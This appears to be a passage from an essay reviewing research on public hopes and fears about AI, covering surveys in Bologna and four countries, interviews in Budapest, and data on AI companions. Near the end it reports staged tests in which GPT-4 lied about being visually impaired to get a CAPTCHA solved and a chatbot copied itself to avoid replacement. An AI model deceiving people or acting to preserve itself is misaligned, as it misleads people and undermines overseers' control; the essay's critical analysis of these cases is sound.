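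In Dihal's account, ease leads to uprising rather than obsolescence, and she treats this as the central pattern of the robot revolt. Dihal also argues that an owner who loses control of rebelling robots may never have had a right to control them.

Another contributor, Kevin LaGrandeur, wrote about artificial slaves in the Renaissance, and his conclusion gives some support to the original pairing of dominance with uprising. Henrickson quotes him as concluding that by developing super-powerful servants "we threaten the very dominion we seek". This is almost exactly the instability argument. LaGrandeur specialises in a different body of literature, but he was writing for a book that Cave and Dihal co-edited.

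### Whose hopes and fears

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal connected the hopes and fears with race. They argued that English-speaking Western culture portrays intelligent machines as white in colour, White in ethnicity, or both. Their examples include stock photographs, research robots, the Terminator, the androids of *Blade Runner* and the voice of HAL 9000.

A white plastic robot doesn't obviously have an ethnicity, so Cave and Dihal cite experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who recoloured pictures of a humanoid robot to match the skin tones of White and Black people. Depending on the experiment, between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that matched its colour, and between 7% and 20% said that race did not apply.

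Cave and Dihal propose that the culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so imagines a machine with those qualities as White. They find it insufficient to say that mostly White designers and film-makers produce White machines without thinking about it. The same industries have often given extraterrestrials the features of other races, as with the villain Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*.

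They then apply this to the framework's hope of ease. Wealthier households already owe much of their leisure to the labour of working-class women of colour, whom their employers often prefer not to notice. A robot servant would give these households the same leisure without any contact with these women. On this reading, the hope of ease includes a wish for a home, or a whole society, without certain people in it. *Scary Robots*, by contrast, treats this hope as an innocent desire to avoid drudgery.

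Cave and Dihal treat obsolescence and uprising together, as two kinds of story about machines becoming superior to people. The machines either do every task better, as in the film *WALL-E*, or outwit and subjugate their makers, as in *Ex Machina*. They argue that White audiences can't imagine Black machines surpassing them, and that this is why the rebels are White even in *Blade Runner*, a film modelled on stories of slave rebellion. Here they combine two fears from different pairs without using the hopes that were supposed to produce them.

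Cave and Dihal warn that these portrayals could also focus the debate about automation on the risks to White middle-class men, although marginalised groups are likely to suffer more.

The evidence for the portrayal is fairly strong, although Cave and Dihal selected their examples rather than counting a sample of films. Their account of the motive is more speculative, and they present the exclusion of people of colour from utopia as a hypothesis. The alien villains are good evidence that film-makers had a choice about how machines should look, but much weaker evidence of why they chose as they did.

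Cave and Dihal also returned to gratification and alienation in *AI Will Always Love You* (2021), which discusses intimate relations with machines. Its subtitle refers to three contradictions in how people imagine these relations. The original framework had paired the hope for gratification with a single fear, alienation.

### Beyond the English-speaking West

Cave and colleagues had warned against generalising the British survey's findings to the rest of the world. They noted that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend, and suggested testing the gratification statement there. This matters for the framework because, if people elsewhere welcome the perfect artificial friend without misgivings, British respondents' unease may come from their culture rather than from the hope itself. Cave and colleagues also called for research on whether other populations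 recognise the eight narratives, and for new frameworks where those narratives don't fit.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was already studying other cultures through its Global AI Narratives project, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The project's stated aim was to understand how different cultures and regions perceive the risks and benefits of AI, and what shapes those perceptions. DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of the AI company DeepMind, partly funded the project.

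The project led to *Imagining AI* (2023), a 25-chapter book that Cave and Dihal edited and arranged by region. Its material ranges from ancient philosophy to government policy. The European part includes chapters on an Italian cyberpunk comic, Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, and the expectations, hopes and fears in German science fiction. Such a collection is good for finding hopes and fears that English-language stories lack, but less so for establishing whether the four pairs hold elsewhere, because the contributors worked on different kinds of material and had no common set of questions. A direct test would put the same eight statements, with better wording, to people in several countries, or ask readers who had never heard of the pairs to sort another culture's stories.

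## How others have used and tested the pairs, 2022–2026

### The eight statements in Bologna

Sartori and Bocca (2022), in *Minding the gap(s)*, reworded the eight statements for a survey in Italy. They emailed a questionnaire to all students and staff at the University of Bologna, and 5,391 people completed it. Respondents said whether each idea made them concerned or excited, and whether they thought it likely to come true in the next 15 years.

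| Statement | What AI might do | Concerned (women / men) | Likely (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Improve treatments and drugs until we live forever | 77% / 64% | 5% / 4% |
| Inhumanity | Improve our bodies until they closely resemble bionic machines | 90% / 72% | 52% / 40% |
| Ease | Free our daily life from routine chores | 25% / 21% | 69% / 61% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for people in work, relationships and social life | 93% / 81% | 64% / 54% |
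| Gratification | Become a friend who listens and fulfils our desires | 55% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Alienation | Meet our needs so well that we prefer it to people | 97% / 91% | 72% / 59% |
| Dominance | Support diplomacy and the military with better information and weapons | 79% / 78% | 65% / 61% |
| Uprising | Make computers so powerful and autonomous that they no longer need human control | 90% / 81% | 29% / 18% |

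Almost everyone surveyed in Bologna was worried about alienation, and most thought it likely. In Britain 51% were concerned about it, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The British figure excludes people who felt only slightly uneasy, because their scores fell in the middle of the scale. In Bologna the excited and the concerned add up to the same total for every statement, which suggests that respondents had no middle option. About three-quarters of the Bologna sample was under 30, and Sartori and Bocca warn that it does not represent Italy.

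The wording differs too, most of all for uprising. The British statement was already mild, but the Bologna version describes only computers that no longer need human control, which arguably includes a driverless metro train. Sartori and Bocca nevertheless treat belief in this statement as a sign that the public imagination has drifted away from technical reality, though someone could expect computers to run unattended within 15 years without being influenced by films. They also write that three in ten respondents found uprising plausible, but the figures in their table work out at about 24%.

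Comparisons within the sample are safer. By the published counts, most people worried about three of the four hopes: 54% about gratification, 71% about immortality and 78% about dominance. Ease worried 23% and was the only hope that most people welcomed.

The answers about likelihood give the pairs mixed support. Overall, 67% expected gratification and 66% expected alienation. We might predict this if people think that a perfect artificial friend and a retreat from human company come together, though the totals don't show whether the same people expected both. For immortality and inhumanity, the gap was much wider. Only 5% expected anyone to live forever, while 47% expected bodies that closely resemble machines. Cave and Dihal could reply that pursuing a longer life is enough to make people less human, whether or not the pursuit succeeds. But the respondents may just have been thinking of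 better artificial limbs.

People with a degree in computing were less concerned than people without any technical background about immortality (57% against 75%), inhumanity (69% against 88%) and obsolescence (78% against 91%). The two groups differed little in their concern about gratification, alienation or dominance. Perhaps computer scientists know more than other people about what machines can do to bodies and jobs, but no more about whether teenagers will neglect their friends or what orders generals will give. The comparison is rough because men were more likely to have such degrees, and the table does not separate training from gender.

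Respondents could also be concerned about a story and still support the technology. About four in five had a favourable opinion of AI. Even among those strongly in favour of developing it further, 94% of women and 87% of men were concerned about alienation. In this group, women were slightly more excited than men about ease (91% against 87%). Drawing on written answers from women on the staff, Sartori and Bocca suggest that this is because women do most of the housework and caring, so they have more to gain from a machine that helps with it.

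In *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution*, a study of tweets from six European countries, Abbonato (2024) assigns the four pairs to health, employment, sociology and surveillance. This makes the pairs easy to apply, but it assumes that each hope and its fear belong to the same part of life, which is one of the things a test should establish.

### Vivid fears and modest hopes in Budapest

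In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked people to imagine futures with AI themselves, rather than react to futures described in survey statements. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or engineering or working in IT. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024–25, after it. The students described a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. Separately, they said what they really expected.

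Students easily came up with bad futures, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships, people no longer needed by anyone, and people cut off from each other. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

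Students imagined the good futures in little detail. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would wash the dishes, cook and clean. Ease was by far the most common theme, and it usually looked like the present with more gadgets. One student started from robot vacuum cleaners and went on to imagine a voice-controlled house. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to a shortage of hopeful stories to draw on.

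Only two of the 60 students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The rest generally thought it had some truth but was greatly exaggerated. The students put the worst futures 100 or 200 years away and thought modest, helpful robots were more achievable. A person can therefore find a fear much easier to picture than the matching hope but still think the hope is more likely.

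This means that the hope and fear in a pair may be logical counterparts and still be very unequal in people's minds. Ease and obsolescence are the clearest case. One student's bad future had robots doing everything while people sat at home feeling useless, as in *WALL-E*. Another student's good future had robots doing the tasks that take up our time. Both students imagined machines taking over human work, but the hopeful one imagined them taking over only the housework.

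This is a problem for the instability argument, which starts from hopes in their full form, such as a life free of work. A robot that washes dishes doesn't need a mind of its own, and few people would feel worthless if they no longer had to wash up. If most people hope only for such conveniences, we could provide them without creating the conditions for what people fear. Cave and Dihal might answer that conveniences accumulate, and that nobody decides which one should be the last. That is a reasonable answer, but it describes a gradual drift in which the danger depends on where people stop adding conveniences.

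The imagination gap may also have little to do with AI. Happy futures of any kind may be hard to describe, and Vicsek and Pinter did not ask about another technology for comparison.

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on science fiction than those interviewed before it. Several in the earlier group had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. Many in the later group had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Earlier students often assumed that machines would not be creative for a very long time, if ever, while some later students worried about artists. Experience didn't reassure everyone, and some found the films more realistic because a chatbot could already speak fluently. The two groups were made up of different people, 30 in each, so the interviews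 can suggest the direction of the change but not its size.

### Whether the big stories crowd out the small ones

Most of the bad futures in Budapest were strong AI narratives, a term from Bory, Natale and Katzenbach's *Strong and weak AI narratives* (2024) for stories that give machines humanlike or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or a will to fight us. Weak AI narratives concern the workings and effects of systems that already exist, and "weak" doesn't refer to how much those systems matter. Both kinds appear in fiction and in news. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi*, about voice assistants and surveillance, is a weak narrative, while a news report that a chatbot has become conscious is a strong one.

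Bory and colleagues object that strong narratives draw attention and money away from existing problems. Their main example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute warned of nonhuman minds that might replace us. Bory and colleagues argue that existing systems were already discriminating against people, producing fake images and raising legal questions about the use of artists' work. If they are right, a framework that makes uprising one of its four fears may encourage the public to focus on the wrong problems.

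The best reply to Bory and colleagues uses their own evidence. They found sweeping claims about AI in the opening passages of policy documents, but much more down-to-earth language in the rules themselves. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, lists specific high-risk uses, including biometrics, education, access to public services and border control. So the sweeping claims did not keep ordinary harms out of the law, and may even have helped to interest legislators. Bory and colleagues also accept that nobody can rule out the more extreme futures. If such futures are possible, they deserve some attention, and the disagreement is about how much.

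The boundary has also become harder to draw. Bory and colleagues class every existing system as weak because each works in a narrow domain, but they also note that professionals use ChatGPT for a wide range of tasks. Obsolescence falls on both sides of the boundary. Vicsek and Pinter put human obsolescence among the remote, film-like risks and the displacement of workers among the immediate ones. Cave and Dihal's category covers both, which hides the large difference between a clerk losing a job to a program and a whole species having nothing left to do.

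Vicsek and Pinter also raise the opposite possibility, that people dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. Neither they nor Bory and colleagues measured how often either mistake happens.

### Dominance and uprising in four countries

The fear of an AI uprising, the subject of the most famous films, also needed testing outside Britain. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They adapted four of the eight statements to weapons and asked which kinds of story people knew, which had most influenced their thinking, and what the stories left out.

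Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and had influenced people most. Uprising was the second most influential everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. Among Japanese respondents, 34% said that none of the four stories had shaped their thinking, compared with 9% of Indian respondents. Japanese respondents also chose "unsure" far more often, so some of the difference may come from how people answer surveys. But many objected to war itself, and Japan's friendly fictional robots had evidently not made them favour robot weapons.

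The popularity of dominance is less impressive given the wording of its statement, which described smarter weapons that people could use "to both attack and protect the humans which created them". A respondent who recognised that story might have been thinking of a loyal robot soldier or of the Terminator. Bode and colleagues also described uprising much more dramatically than the earlier surveys had, as a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators. Because "uprising" has meant computers more powerful than us in Britain, computers that need no supervision in Bologna, and a machine revolution in these four countries, nobody can combine the three results into a measure of how many people fear one.

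In the written answers, which are more revealing, Bode and colleagues found little sign of the hope for dominance, meaning military power over others. India was a partial exception, as some respondents there said that AI would help the army protect people. Elsewhere, and especially in the United States, people worried about "malice", Bode and colleagues' term for somebody using AI weapons for bad purposes, or about the weapons malfunctioning. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may be less influential than researchers assume.

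Malice is a strong alternative to uprising as the fear paired with dominance. An uprising requires the weapon to disobey, whereas a malicious ruler needs it to obey perfectly. Malice also covers people subject to someone else's weapons, whom the original pair leaves out. The fear of revolt persists, though. French respondents often wrote about losing control of AI, and more than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra-One*, which are uprising stories.

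### The fears and the events of 2026

Cave and Dihal acknowledged in 2019 that people's perceptions of AI might be quite detached from the reality of the technology. That was easier to say before ordinary people could talk to AI systems. Now that they can, alienation is the fear that looks most different.

Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social and emotional purposes.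 Of that 27%, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of American adults who use the internet.

The story of alienation goes further than this, because in it people prefer the machine, as Hoffmann's Nathanael does when he drops his fiancée for an automaton. Such a preference is still unusual. In Gallup's survey, 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Marianas Variety's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on 3,800 people aged 11 to 25, of whom 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends and 61% with parents.

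The hope of gratification has fallen short as well. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companions a medium rating than a high or a low one. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes research on more than 2,000 people over 12 months, which found that talking to a chatbot did not make them less lonely. This fits the pairing quite well, since a mediocre AI companion neither satisfies people nor draws them away from others. The pairing could be tested further by comparing countries. Almost half of the young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland, so if gratification leads to alienation, the Australians should be withdrawing from other people more than the Poles.

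The European survey also contains a small counterpart to the fear of obsolescence. Only 37% found it easy to discuss personal matters with a psychologist, well below the figure for chatbots. A chatbot can evidently do something that people used to need a trained person for. But finding a chatbot easier to talk to doesn't mean that it gives better help, or that any psychologist has lost work. Even widespread job losses would fall short of full obsolescence, in which nobody needs people for anything.

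Chatbots have done much less to bring inhumanity closer, because talking to one doesn't change the body. AI weapons are more developed. Bode and colleagues point out that states are investing more and more in military AI, so people who fear its misuse are worried about machines that governments are trying to build.

Uprising is the most disputed case. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argues that we can learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of machines with a will to survive. It disputes two popular examples. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, hired a human to do it and falsely claimed to be visually impaired. The transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it an account and a false name. The computer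 scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. In the transcripts of a similar test, researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs.

These details count against the idea that either system had developed a desire of its own, but they don't make the behaviour harmless. Nobody gave GPT-4 the lie about its eyesight. The chatbot in the server test was more like the system that threw its pancake as high as it could than like Skynet, but a system that follows a reckless instruction too well can still escape people's control. Both examples come from staged tests of older models, so they can't establish how newer systems behave when they have more freedom to act.

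The essay's most interesting argument is about usefulness. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it had to keep working to maintain. Such a machine would sometimes refuse tasks to save its strength and would make a poor assistant. This contradicts Dihal's view that the same qualities make a machine useful and able to refuse. If Di Paolo is right, today's systems are useful partly because they lack the independence they would need to rebel.

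That would make a deliberate revolt less likely, but it wouldn't make the systems safe. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of the survival stories, told Quanta that a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was "just role-playing".
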